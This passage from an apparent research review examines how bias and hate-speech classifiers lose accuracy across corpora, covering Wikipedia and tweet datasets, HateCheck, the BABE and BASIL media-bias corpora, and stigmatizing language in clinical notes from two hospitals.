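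A classifier can learn to treat talk about editing Wikipedia as harmless and unfamiliar conversation as probably toxic. For example, when Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained BERT only on the Wikipedia-specific topics, it wrongly flagged many more harmless tweets than when they trained it on the other topics.

They then trained BERT on the full corpus, and again without the harmless comments from the eleven topics. The table shows the share of tweets that each version classified correctly.

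| Tweets | Full corpus | Without Wikipedia-specific harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| Founta, abusive | 94% | 96% |
| Founta, hateful | 62% | 67% |
| Waseem, racist | 35% | 40% |
| Waseem, sexist | 26% | 30% |
| Founta, harmless | 96% | 97% |

The removal also changed the class balance, but that does not explain the improvement. Removing harmless comments at random instead led the classifier to catch more toxic tweets but also to flag more harmless ones. Macro-F1 on Wikipedia was 0.89 with or without the removal, so testing on Wikipedia alone would not have revealed the problem.

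The gains are small, though, and the improved classifier still missed 70% of the sexist tweets. None of the 20 topics was strongly associated with sexism, so the classifier probably had few examples of it to learn from. More data of the same kind would not have helped much, since tripling a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments left the scores unchanged.

### Slurs and swear words in three corpora

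In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) measured how strongly slurs and swear words are associated with the labels in three tweet corpora, Davidson, Founta and AbuseEval. In AbuseEval, experts relabelled OLID's offensive tweets. The keywords were 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts. The last column gives Cramér's V, calculated from the paper's chi-squared statistics, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one and allows for differences in corpus size.

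| Corpus | Tweets with a keyword | Abusive or offensive, with keyword | Abusive or offensive, without keyword | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 99% | 84% | 22% | 0.16 |
| AbuseEval | 15% | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |
| Founta | 32% | 83% | 8% | 0.76 |

Davidson and colleagues searched for slurs directly, yet their corpus has the weakest association between slurs and harmful labels. Their search also returned harmless tweets containing the keywords, and these tweets make up 96% of the harmless class. In Founta's corpus the figure is 8%, because that team began with a random sample. Whether a classifier learns to treat slurs as a shortcut therefore depends less on how many slurs a corpus contains than on whether the harmless examples contain them too. The instructions may also have contributed, since Davidson's annotators had to consider more than the words in isolation, while Founta's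 worked from brief definitions.

Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on each of the three corpora. The classifier trained on Davidson rarely flagged harmless tweets for containing a keyword, and the one trained on Founta did so most often. But Davidson's corpus has only 22 hateful tweets without a keyword, too few to learn from. All three classifiers tended to label abuse without keywords as harmless, and did so more often than they flagged harmless tweets for containing a keyword. Both errors persisted when the classifiers were tested on a different corpus, where abuse without keywords was even harder to detect. The results come from a single type of model, and a longer keyword list would have moved some tweets into the group with keywords.

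### HatEval's mismatched training and test sets

The official training and test sets of a single corpus can differ in the same way. Atapattu, Herath and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Detection of Cyberbullying Against Women and Immigrants and Cross-domain Adaptability*, trained a classifier on HatEval's training set, and it scored a macro-F1 of only 0.49 on the test set. They had scored above 0.9 with a similar model in another competition, so they counted how often tweets with certain terms were labelled as hate speech. Every tweet with #buildthatwall had that label in the training set, compared with about 20% in the test set.

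*Towards Interpretable Multilingual Detection of Hate Speech against Immigrants and Women* (2020) reports that tweets with #BuildThatWall or #BuildTheWall were labelled as hate 98% of the time in the training data but 35% of the time in the test data. For tweets containing "bitch", the figures were 78% and 43%.

Atapattu and colleagues merged the official sets, shuffled the tweets and divided them again. About 60% of the #buildthatwall tweets in each part were then hateful. Dividing the data this way raised the classifier's macro-F1 by 24 points, to 0.73.

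These counts don't show whether people used the hashtags differently in the test tweets or the annotators judged those tweets differently. The second paper gives some evidence that the annotators judged differently, since it found test tweets labelled harmless that resembled training tweets labelled as hate. If the labels are inconsistent, reshuffling gives both sets the same mixture of inconsistent labels without correcting them.

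The flaw also distorts comparisons between corpora. *What Did You Learn To Hate?* (Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues, 2023) tested five language models on HatEval's tweets about immigrants. The models had a macro-F1 of 0.38 to 0.42 after training on HatEval's own data, and 0.57 to 0.69 after training on Founta. Every model scored 19 to 28 points higher after training on Founta, so the drop measured from the target in-corpus score is negative. A researcher who did not know about the split might conclude that these classifiers transfer unusually well. Scores on the official test set are also not comparable with scores on a random split of the same corpus.

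### Changing only the topic or the target

Toraman and colleagues tested transfer between topics under a single labelling scheme. They collected 20,000 English tweets on each of five topics: religion, gender, race, politics and sports. They used mostly neutral search terms, such as "church" and "referee", and drew annotators for every topic from the same pool of 20 students. Each topic had between 1,313 and 1,610 hateful tweets, so label shift between topics was small.

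Gender was the hardest topic to transfer to. On gender texts, classifiers trained on other topics reached 89% to 93% of the score of one trained on gender. The same comparison gave 93% to 101% for the remaining topics. Classifiers trained on sports texts transferred worst, perhaps because of the slang in those texts.

These percentages make the transfer look better than it was. The researchers used weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, and about two-thirds of the tweets are normal. A program that labels every tweet normal would score about 0.52, or 64% of the score of a classifier trained on the target topic. The average transfer kept 96% of that classifier's score, but only about 89% of its advantage over labelling every tweet normal.

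The score is also not sensitive enough to distinguish a new topic from a new labelling scheme, since a complete change of corpus lowers it only slightly more than a change of topic does. A classifier trained on HateXplain scored 0.769 on the whole corpus without further training, which is 94% of the 0.816 that BERT scored after training on that corpus.

In *DoDo Learning*, Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2024) used macro-F1 instead. They collected 28,000 tweets that mentioned British members of parliament (MPs) or footballers in England's top divisions, with equal numbers about men and women. Annotators labelled each tweet positive, neutral, critical or abusive.

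| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 when trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 0.724 | 0.722 |
| Women | Men | 0.690 | 0.718 |
| Footballers | MPs | 0.576 | 0.682 |
| MPs | Footballers | 0.560 | 0.654 |

Changing the sex of the people mentioned lowered scores by at most 3 points, while changing their profession lowered them by 9 to 11. The result for profession is harder to interpret because the team labelled tweets about footballers and MPs in separate batches, and changed its procedure after the first because crowd workers had struggled with the task. Class balance also differed, with abuse making up 1% to 3% of the test tweets about footballers and 12% to 13% of those about MPs. The texts alone therefore probably account for only part of the 9 to 11 point drop.

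Variety in the training texts helped even without more labels. With 3,000 training tweets, a classifier trained on a single profession scored 0.66 or 0.67 on the whole test set, and one trained on a mixture of all four groups scored 0.70.

### Word lists that transfer better than models

If a classifier learns cues that hold only in its training corpus, a general list of abusive words might do better on other corpora. In *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) found that such a list did better at locating the toxic words within a text. They used HateXplain and a set of Civil Comments in which annotators had marked the toxic passages. The table gives F1 on toxic texts, assuming the texts are already known to be toxic. The cross-corpus columns give the results of training on one corpus and testing on the other.

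| Method | HateXplain, in-corpus | HateXplain, cross-corpus | Civil Comments, in-corpus | Civil Comments, cross-corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Word list built from the training corpus | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Existing general word list | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The general list had the advantage of not depending on either corpus. Its simplicity does not explain why it did better across corpora, because the list built from the training corpus was just as simple and transferred worst. The general list still missed toxicity that was less obvious, and the program that applied it matched parts of words, such as "lame" in "blame".

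In this experiment, the annotation task changed along with the texts. HateXplain's annotators marked words that justified their decision, while Civil Comments' annotators marked toxic passages, so BERT may have learned to mark words that the other corpus leaves unmarked. Schouten and colleagues also note that language models have generalised better in studies that classify whole messages. A word list is therefore a useful baseline for finding explicit abuse, but these results don't show that it could replace a classifier.

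### Drift over time

Corpora also become outdated. A classifier trained on tweets from 2018 may associate hate with hashtags that people no longer use, and its training data lacks newer slurs and names.

The Waseem corpus has also shrunk as its tweets disappeared from Twitter. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko had a copy with 1,976 racist tweets, while Swamy and colleagues could retrieve only 17. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, so its loss could explain almost the whole difference.

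This case shows how a corpus decays, but it does not measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when language changes. To measure that loss, researchers would train a classifier on one year's posts and test it on posts from later years, with both sets labelled under the same scheme. The transfer experiments above do not separate the effect of time from the effects of topic, platform or target.

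### When a shortcut is also evidence

Some of these cues are useful. Slurs and swear words often do signal abuse, and a classifier that ignored them would miss a lot of it. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 95% of the tweets in Founta's corpus that contain the word "fuck" are labelled toxic. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's results also support this point. In the most profane of their 20 topics, the classifier caught at least 99% of the tweets in every abusive class. It correctly passed only 26% of the harmless tweets in that topic, but the topic contained just 0.1% of all the harmless tweets.

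However, the few false alarms are concentrated among people who use such words without hostility, including members of a targeted group who have reclaimed a slur. The labels in the corpus may hide this problem, because annotators can also judge a text by the word alone. Yin and Zubiaga found a friendly, reclaimed use of the n-word that Founta's annotators had labelled hateful. Lu and colleagues found that 97% of Founta's tweets with one spelling of that word are labelled toxic, but some of those labels may reflect the annotators' reaction to the word rather than what the writer meant.

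Lu and colleagues call a word's effect useful when it depends on the rest of the sentence, and misleading when it is the same in any context. Their classifier estimates the prediction it would make from the suspect words alone and subtracts this from its full prediction. They report that it generalised better to unfamiliar data than earlier methods. But it needs a list of suspect words, and theirs contains insults and group names, so it would not correct for reliance on a word like "football".

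Controlled test sentences can distinguish the two effects without using an existing corpus's labels. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases in 29 categories. It pairs each harmless case with a hateful one that differs as little as possible, such as "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". A classifier that relies on the shared words will give both the same label. The table shows how often two BERT classifiers and Perspective flagged the cases in six categories.

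| Test cases | Correct response | BERT classifiers | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | flag | 60% and 41% | 66% |
| Reclaimed slurs | do not flag | 61% and 67% | 72% |
| Hate expressed with profanity | flag | 83% and 73% | 100% |
| Harmless profanity | do not flag | 1% and 0% | 2% |
| Neutral statements that name a group | do not flag | 79% and 41% | 16% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | do not flag | 73% and 67% | 84% |

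All three systems flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones, so they were reacting more to the words than to how they were used. The comparison is not exact, because not every slur has a reclaimed use. The systems handled profanity much better. Perspective flagged every hateful case with profanity and almost none of the harmless ones. But the hateful cases also name a group, and one BERT classifier relied on the group name itself as a cue, flagging 79% of neutral sentences that name one.

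HateCheck is a limited test because its sentences average about nine words, most come from templates, and its definition covers only abuse of protected groups. A classifier trained to detect any abuse will fail the cases that insult an individual because it follows its own labelling scheme. *DefVerify* (2024) found large drops in performance when classifiers moved from their own test sets to an expanded HateCheck, and attributed them to models that learned the data but not the intended definition. Some of the drop could also come from the unfamiliar style of the sentences.

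Newer models still rely on some of these shortcuts. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gave three language models a definition of hate speech but no training examples. Llama-3 wrongly flagged 8% of the neutral statements that name a group, but 71% of reclaimed slurs and 94% of the cases that quote hate to condemn it. On quoted hate, Mistral's error rate was 77% and Flan-T5's was 85%. The study did not fine-tune the models on a hate speech corpus, so the way one such corpus was sampled can't fully explain these errors.

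Guard models can be even worse at distinguishing reclaimed slurs from abusive ones. In the audit *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), the guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs tested. Omni-Moderation, another moderation model, gave many reclaimed uses high scores for harassment and hate. General-purpose models were not consistently better or worse than models built for moderation.

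*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) adapts HateCheck to compare how four current language models judge the same sentence when only the group it names changes. This comparison does not work for slurs that apply to only one group, and 81 of HateCheck's templates test reclaimed slurs.

The same errors can distort evaluations of language models. *DART* (2026) trains language models to acknowledge differences between groups when they are relevant. Among the answers whose hate scores rose most, a hate detector flagged 28% before the training and 68% after it, although a separate toxicity score fell. Rewriting the answers to avoid trigger words reduced the flagged share to 46%. The rest were harder to fix, because an answer that refutes a hateful claim often has to name the group or repeat the claim.

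## News: detectors trained on one definition of media bias

A news sentence can slant a report without using loaded words. The news corpora BABE and BASIL label such sentences differently, and most recent measurements of transfer between news corpora test detectors trained on BABE against BASIL's labels.

### Loaded words and selected facts

BABE's labels cover only bias in word choice. Spinde and colleagues picked single sentences by hand from articles published between 2017 and 2020, aiming for more biased sentences than neutral ones. Annotators marked the words that made a sentence biased, then labelled the whole sentence. They discussed their labels as a group every week for the first three weeks, and a label stood only if the annotator could give a reason for it. Their agreement was still only moderate (alpha of 0.40).

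BASIL's annotators read three whole articles about the same event, without knowing which outlet had published each one. Fan and colleagues asked them to mark any passage likely to change a reader's feelings about one of the main people or groups in the story. To decide whether a fact was relevant background or informational bias, the annotators checked whether the other two articles included it. In a Fox News report on Democratic candidates who demanded the release of the Mueller report, they marked a passage saying that the candidates also "sought to gather new supporters and their email addresses", words that would be harmless in an article about campaigning.

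| | BABE | BASIL |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2017 to 2020 | 2010 to 2019 |
| What annotators read | single sentences | three articles on one event |
| What counts as bias | loaded wording | loaded wording or slanted choice of facts |
| Share of sentences with bias | 49% | at most 21% |

Suppose a report on a council vote included the sentence "Councillor Dana Reed, who paid a fine for a late tax return in 2011, voted for the new library." The wording is plain and the fact may be true, but the fine has nothing to do with the library and makes Reed look bad. BASIL's annotators would probably mark it as informational bias, especially if the other two articles on the vote left it out. BABE's annotators would find no loaded words and label the sentence non-biased. A detector trained on BABE learns to treat plain wording as unbiased, so it is unlikely to flag this sentence.

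A detector trained on BASIL would also struggle if it read one sentence at a time. *HierBias* (Li, Yan and Dong, 2026) expresses the problem with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If y is the label, s the sentence and C the rest of the article, the context reduces uncertainty about the label by H(y | s) − H(y | s, C). This reduction could be large for the sentence about Reed, because the label depends on whether the article is about libraries or about councillors' taxes. Even a detector that reads the full article has less information than BASIL's annotators, who compared three articles.

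### From BABE to BASIL

In *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026) fine-tuned BERT and three related language models on BABE. They tested each on held-out BABE sentences and, without further training, on BASIL. They labelled a BASIL sentence as biased if it contained at least one marked passage of either kind. The scores are macro-F1.

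| Model | BABE | BASIL | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.85 | 0.70 | 15 |
| DistilBERT | 0.78 | 0.62 | 16 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.61 | 17 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 21 |

Fahs and colleagues name three differences between the corpora whose effects they cannot separate. The articles cover different events and topics, BASIL also counts informational bias, and converting marked passages into sentence labels may add noise. After the conversion, a sentence with one loaded adjective has the same label as a sentence that is entirely irrelevant.

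The corpora also differ in class balance. The sentence counts Fan and colleagues give for their experiments imply that 448 of BASIL's 7,984 sentences have lexical bias and 1,221 have informational bias. A detector that catches 80% of biased sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the others has a macro-F1 of 0.85 when half the sentences are biased, and 0.83 at BASIL's balance. For one that catches 90% and wrongly flags 20%, the scores are 0.85 and 0.78. The difference in class balance alone could therefore explain 2 to 7 points of RoBERTa's 15-point drop.

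The difference in definition could explain an even larger drop in score. A perfect detector of lexical bias would flag 448 sentences in BASIL and miss nearly all of the 1,221 with informational bias. Its macro-F1 on the converted labels would be about 0.67, or slightly higher if some sentences contain both kinds of bias. RoBERTa scored 0.70, so it must also have flagged a fair number of sentences with informational bias.

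One likely reason is that the two kinds overlap in practice. Almost half of BASIL's informational bias is in quotations, where journalists can use other people's heated language. *HierBias* and the BABE experiments treat word choice and choice of facts as distinct, but the two can be hard to separate. In an example from *Disentangling Structure and Style* (2023), BASIL labels as informational bias a sentence about an Arizona group that spent a day "scurrying to make travel arrangements" after a call from Donald Trump. A detector could flag the sentence because of the word "scurrying" and be scored as correctly finding informational bias.

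BASIL is also difficult for models trained on it. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BASIL in 2019, its F1 was 0.31 for lexical bias and 0.43 for informational bias. Given the sentence counts above, these correspond to macro-F1 scores of about 0.63 and 0.67. BERT trained on BABE scored 0.61 on BASIL with the two kinds of bias combined. The tasks are not identical, but these scores differ by far less than the 17 points that BERT lost between BABE and BASIL. Much of that drop probably reflects how hard BASIL is for any model. Training the same model on BASIL's combined labels, with as many sentences as it had from BABE, would test this directly.

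Fahs and colleagues also tested models that had no training on bias labels. These models predict whether one statement follows from another, and the researchers used them to check whether each sentence implied "This example is biased". The RoBERTa version scored 0.63 on BABE and 0.54 on BASIL. It was not trained on BABE's labels, so learning them cannot explain its 9-point drop. The comparison relies on one model, which is larger than the fine-tuned RoBERTa, because the other three did no better than guessing even on BABE.

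All the results come from one train-test split of BABE and one random seed. With about 740 test sentences, the BABE scores have a margin of error of roughly 3 points. This margin is too small to explain drops of 15 points or more, but the one-point difference between BERT and DistilBERT on BASIL is not meaningful. DeBERTa-v3 may have scored poorly because the researchers used the same low learning rate for every model and did not tune it.

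### Scoring lexical bias separately

Fahs and colleagues propose testing detectors on BASIL's lexical bias (loaded wording) alone, which would only require recounting the existing predictions. If a BABE-trained detector caught about as many lexically biased sentences in BASIL as it does in BABE, but missed most of those with informational bias, the wider definition would be the main cause of the drop. If it also missed the lexical bias, the cause would have to be something else, such as new topics or the annotators' standards.

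Macro-F1 would be the wrong measure for this test because it depends on class balance. If the sentences with only informational bias were removed, fewer than 7% of the remaining sentences would be biased, and the detector that catches 80% of biased sentences and wrongly flags 10% of unbiased ones would score only 0.72. The test should instead measure recall for each kind of bias and the false positive rate on sentences with no marked passage.

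Even in this test, the definitions would differ. A loaded word counts in BASIL only if it affects how readers feel about a main person or group in the story, while BABE has no such condition. BASIL's lexical labels are also noisy. The passages that two annotators independently marked for lexical bias overlapped with an F1 of only 0.14, against 0.34 for informational bias, and the final labels came from discussion. Low recall on lexical bias could therefore mean that the detector had failed or that the annotators had overlooked loaded words.

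### What a higher BABE score is worth

Scores on BABE have risen since 2021, when Spinde and colleagues' best model had a macro-F1 of 0.80. The multi-task model MAGPIE reached 0.84 in 2024. Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (*To Bias or Not to Bias*, 2025) reported 0.93 for a RoBERTa model called bias-detector, averaged over five splits of the corpus. They did not test it on any other corpus.

The last jump is doubtful even as a measure of performance on BABE. In the later paper *Explaining News Bias Detection*, Ghosh (2025) tested bias-detector on a fixed set of held-out BABE sentences, and it scored 0.85. The original evaluation may explain the difference. Ghosh and colleagues write that they fine-tuned the model on "the full BABE dataset", published the best version and then evaluated it. If they did not retrain it for each split of the data, they tested it on many sentences it had trained on.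 A model that scored 0.95 on the three-quarters of the corpus it had trained on and 0.85 on the rest would average about 0.93. Their description does not rule out retraining, so this is only a possible explanation.

A detector's lead on BABE can also disappear when biased sentences are rarer. Ghosh compared bias-detector with DA-RoBERTa, an older detector that had some extra training on Wikipedia edits before it was trained on BABE. The counts below follow from the reported scores for 1,000 test sentences, 559 of them biased.

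| | bias-detector | DA-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Biased sentences caught | 448 | 394 |
| False positives | 37 | 12 |
| Macro-F1 on BABE's test set | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Macro-F1 if a fifth of sentences were biased | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Only the class balance changes in the last row, where it is closer to that of whole articles. DA-RoBERTa then overtakes bias-detector because it has fewer false positives. Raising bias-detector's threshold might not remove its false positives without also losing many correct detections. Ghosh measured how much each word contributed to bias-detector's decisions and found that individual words had a stronger effect in false positives than in correct detections.

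Better models seem to keep their advantage over weaker ones. The four models that Fahs and colleagues fine-tuned rank in the same order on both corpora, except that BERT and DistilBERT tie on BABE. RoBERTa led BERT by 7 points on BABE and 9 on BASIL. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with HierBias, which processes each sentence together with others from the same article. It scored 0.853 on BABE, 2.6 points above bias-detector, and led by 3.1 points on BASIL without adaptation.

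They credit the gain on BASIL to the use of context, but BABE has little context to learn from. Its first 1,700 sentences come from 1,000 articles, fewer than two per article. HierBias was also trained to predict the type of bias, which may account for some of its lead. A researcher choosing between models can reasonably start with their BABE scores, but those scores don't predict a model's accuracy under another definition of bias.

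### Twenty-two corpora in one benchmark

Wessel, Horych and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing MBIB*, tried to measure media bias detection more broadly. They reviewed 115 datasets and kept 22, discarding the rest for reasons such as being unavailable, unlabelled, too small or of poor quality. They planned nine tasks but had no usable data for one of them, detecting bias in which events and sources journalists choose to cover. For the other eight, they converted every label to biased or unbiased and tested five language models. The table gives the best F1 for each task.

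| Task | All texts pooled | Average over corpora |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Racial bias | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Gender bias | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Context within an article | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Linguistic bias | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Political bias | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Cognitive bias | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Fake news | 0.68 | 0.75 |

(MBIB calls the last column a macro score, but it averages over corpora, not classes.)

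Wessel and colleagues conclude that cognitive and political bias are among the hardest types to detect, and that hate speech, racial bias and gender bias are the easiest. The ranking depends on how the scores are averaged. Racial bias has the second-highest score when every text is weighted equally, but the second-lowest when its two corpora are weighted equally.

The political and cognitive bias tasks have almost identical pooled scores because they use largely the same data. BIGNEWS, a corpus of 2.3 million items, supplies over 99% of the texts for each task. Its labels rate outlets rather than individual texts, and MBIB merges "left" and "right" into "biased". A low score on these tasks may therefore show only that one sentence reveals little about the outlet that published it. MBIB also defines cognitive bias as readers' choice of what to read and trust, but neither corpus in that task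 records those choices.

The conversion to two labels also hides BASIL's main distinction. MBIB places BASIL under linguistic bias, alongside BABE, although most of BASIL's marked passages contain informational bias. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover informational bias. MBIB is useful for comparing models on varied data, but it doesn't measure transfer, because each model is trained and tested on random parts of the same pooled corpora.

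### Smaller drops in BEADs and an earlier detector

Raza, Rahman and Zhang (2024) did test detectors on outside data in *BEADS*, and the drops were much smaller. They built their corpus, BEADs, from news and social media texts, and defined bias as prejudice about characteristics such as gender, race or religion. They discarded the labels of the existing corpora they drew on. GPT-4 relabelled 50,000 texts, and a team of experts and students reviewed the results. The table gives accuracy for three models fine-tuned on these labels.

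| Task and outside corpus | DistilBERT | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, tested on MBIB | 0.85 to 0.81 | 0.85 to 0.83 | 0.84 to 0.80 |
| Toxicity, tested on ToxiGen | 0.84 to 0.80 | 0.85 to 0.82 | 0.85 to 0.79 |
| Sentiment, tested on Financial News | 0.87 to 0.78 | 0.87 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.77 |

The bias detectors lost only 2 to 4 points, but MBIB is a weak test of transfer for BEADs. Both collections take texts from Jigsaw's Civil Comments, a corpus of hyperpartisan news and a corpus of news about Ukraine. BEADs also includes the 1,700 sentences that became the first part of BABE, which is in MBIB. Some test texts may therefore have been in the training data, or at least have come from the same source. The labels differ, since BEADs uses GPT-4 and MBIB uses the original annotators or outlet ratings. The small drop suggests that the two sets of labels largely agree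 on these texts, but it is little evidence of how the detectors would do on unfamiliar news. The drops were larger, at 3 to 9 points, on ToxiGen and Financial News, which are not among the listed sources of BEADs.

An earlier detector's score dropped by a similarly small amount on data that differed more from its training texts. Raza, Bamgbose and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Bias Detection*, trained it on 6,540 texts from BABE, clinical notes, and news about climate and occupations. A program flagged sentences that contained words from a list of biased terms or resembled examples written by experts, and four experts reviewed what it flagged. The detector's F1 was 0.94 on held-out texts and 0.90 on a SemEval-2018 corpus, for which the team adapted other researchers' valence labels to stand for bias.

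Valence differs from bias because a text can be bitterly negative without being unfair to anyone. A detector could score highly on valence labels by responding to negative language in general. The word list would make this more likely, since it includes terms such as "lazy", "savage" and "worthless".

The reported figures also need checking. One comparison model has an F1 higher than both its precision and its recall, which is impossible. The detector's AUC is only 0.81, which is hard to reconcile with its F1 of 0.94 unless more than two-thirds of the test texts are biased. In that case, flagging every text would already give an F1 above 0.80. The four-point drop is therefore weak evidence that the detector would work on a new corpus.

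### Labels for outlets and whole articles

Labelling articles by outlet rating takes little effort because one rating covers everything an outlet publishes. These ratings can be checked against BASIL, whose annotators also judged the politics of each article without knowing its source. *Detecting Media Bias in News Articles using Gaussian Bias Distributions* (2020) reports that 50 of the 100 Fox News articles were labelled right-leaning, as were 10 from the Huffington Post. Labelling every Fox article as right-leaning would therefore contradict the annotators half the time.

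However, outlets differ consistently when they cover the same event. Fan and colleagues also had annotators rank the three articles in each set from liberal to conservative. The annotators ranked Fox as more liberal, or the Huffington Post as more conservative, than its reputation suggests in only 17 of the 100 sets. So an outlet's rating is better evidence of how its article compares with others on the same event than of whether that article is biased.

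Spinde and colleagues tested whether such labels help to detect biased wording. They collected about 129,000 headlines and automatically labelled those from partisan outlets as biased and those from outlets with high journalistic standards as neutral. Training on the headlines first and then on BABE raised BERT's score from 0.789 to 0.804, a gain of about one standard error, and left RoBERTa's unchanged at 0.799. Both models also trained on BABE's own labels, so the experiment doesn't show how a detector trained only on outlet ratings would perform. BASIL would allow a stricter test, because the same detector could be scored against the outlet's rating, the annotators' label for the article and the passages they marked.

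## Clinical notes: valence across specialties and hospitals

When a detector is trained on BABE and tested on BASIL, both the texts and the definition of bias change. Research on patient records comes closer to changing only the texts. Landi and colleagues had the same three clinicians label passages from two hospitals under the same instructions, and their best classifier still scored 30 points lower in macro-F1 on passages from the second hospital.

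### Judgement in patient records

*Artificial Intolerance* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of stigmatizing language. Blame holds patients responsible for their illness, doubt suggests they are lying or exaggerating, and maligning character portrays them as difficult or undesirable. Writing that a patient "claims to be in pain" instead of "reports pain", for example, casts doubt on the patient. Privileging language, such as calling a patient "pleasant", can reveal preferential treatment if clinicians reserve it for certain patients.

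Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records* that the stigmatizing language clinicians use is mostly common terms that stigmatize only in certain contexts. Clinicians also can't avoid sensitive subjects, because they have a duty to record facts such as drug use.

Whether "difficult" is stigmatizing depends on what it describes. In the obstetric notes, "Pediatrics was in attendance due to a difficult extraction" describes a delivery, and the annotators labelled it neutral. In the Boston notes, they labelled "He was a difficult historian" stigmatizing because it describes a patient (a "historian" here is someone giving an account of their own illness). A difficult extraction would also be neutral in Boston, so the difference between the two sets of notes is covariate shift. It resembles concept shift when a classifier relies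 mainly on the word "difficult", because the same word then goes with different labels.

Relying on the word often gives a classifier the right label. Harrigian and colleagues tested a program that gave each passage the most common label for its search term, ignoring the context. Its macro-F1 was between 0.55 and 0.83, depending on the task and hospital, compared with 0.78 to 0.93 for a BERT model that also used the context.

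### One scheme, two sets of notes

Landi and colleagues collected 62 terms from earlier studies and asked four medical experts how stigmatizing and how privileging each one was. They kept the 55 terms with a strong enough average rating on either scale. The experts agreed on 80% of the stigmatizing ratings but only 48% of the privileging ones.

The team then searched 225,103 notes on deliveries at Mount Sinai in New York and took a short passage around each match. The second set of passages came from discharge summaries for inpatients and emergency patients in MIMIC-IV, a research collection of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

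| | Mount Sinai obstetric notes | MIMIC-IV discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 1,015 | 275 |
| Terms found | 42 of 55 | 55 of 55 |
| Selection | random | five per term |
| Neutral | 54% | 60% |
| Privileging | 26.9% | 12.7% |
| Stigmatizing | 18.7% | 26.9% |

Landi and colleagues take the difference in class shares as evidence that specialty influences how clinicians write, but the selection method could also have produced the difference. In the obstetric sample, some terms appear once and one appears 127 times, so common words dominate. The MIMIC-IV sample takes five passages per term, so a rare word counts as much as a common one. If harsh words are rarer than polite ones, this method raises the stigmatizing share in any specialty. Reweighting the obstetric passages so that every term counts equally would test this explanation without new labels.

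The annotators may also have applied the instructions less consistently to the Boston notes. They agreed closely on 100 obstetric passages (Gwet's AC2 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but the team didn't measure agreement on any passages from MIMIC-IV. Two of the published MIMIC-IV examples are hard to reconcile. The annotators labelled a wife's report that her husband was increasingly argumentative as neutral, but a daughter's report that her father was unwilling to eat as stigmatizing. The instructions don't cover relatives' accounts of the patient's behaviour.

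### Scores at the two hospitals

The researchers compared fine-tuned models with larger models that they only prompted. GatorTron is a language model of about BERT's size, pretrained on clinical text, and Med42 is a version of Llama trained on medical text. In most of the runs below, the input included both the search term and the passage. The scores are macro-F1.

| Model | Method | Obstetric notes | MIMIC-IV |
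|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | fine-tuned, term named | 0.957 | 0.660 |
| GatorTron | fine-tuned, passage only | 0.946 | 0.677 |
| BERT | fine-tuned, term named | 0.946 | 0.593 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | fine-tuned, term named | 0.953 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | instruction only, term named | 0.778 | 0.599 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | optimised prompt with obstetric examples | 0.835 | 0.592 |
| Med42-70B | instruction only, term named | 0.724 | 0.587 |
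| Med42-70B | optimised prompt with obstetric examples | 0.870 | 0.618 |

The fine-tuned models clearly outperformed the prompted ones on the obstetric notes, but most of their lead disappeared in Boston, where the fine-tuned BERT and Llama models did no better than the prompted ones. GatorTron still led the best prompted model by 4 to 6 points there, but that is within the margin of error of about 6 points for each score.

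The two models given only an instruction and the search term were not trained on either set of labels, yet they scored 18 and 14 points lower on MIMIC-IV. The Boston passages therefore seem inherently harder, which could account for about half of GatorTron's 30-point drop. (Without the search term, both models scored below 0.45 on both sets, which is too low to infer much about difficulty.) The change in class shares probably explains no more than a point or two of the drop.

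### Recalculating the drop

Landi and colleagues report that GatorTron's score fell by 44% when they trained it on obstetrics and tested it on MIMIC-IV, and by only 11% in the other direction. As a share of the starting score, the first fall (from 0.957 to 0.660) is 31% and the second (from 0.803 to 0.714, in the paper's appendix) is 11%. As a share of the final score, they are 45% and 12%, so the published 44% probably comes from dividing by the final score.

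That asymmetry is still large, but it depends on measuring the drop from the source score. The appendix also has the scores needed to measure the drop from the target score, which is the score of a classifier trained on data from the test hospital. The table gives both drops, in points, for GatorTron's three training methods. Prompt-based fine-tuning trains the model to fill in a missing word after "This sentence is".

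| Training method | Obstetrics to MIMIC-IV, from source score | MIMIC-IV to obstetrics, from source score | Obstetrics to MIMIC-IV, from target score | MIMIC-IV to obstetrics, from target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27 | 0 | −8 | 36 |
| Prompt-based | 36 | 9 | 21 | 23 |
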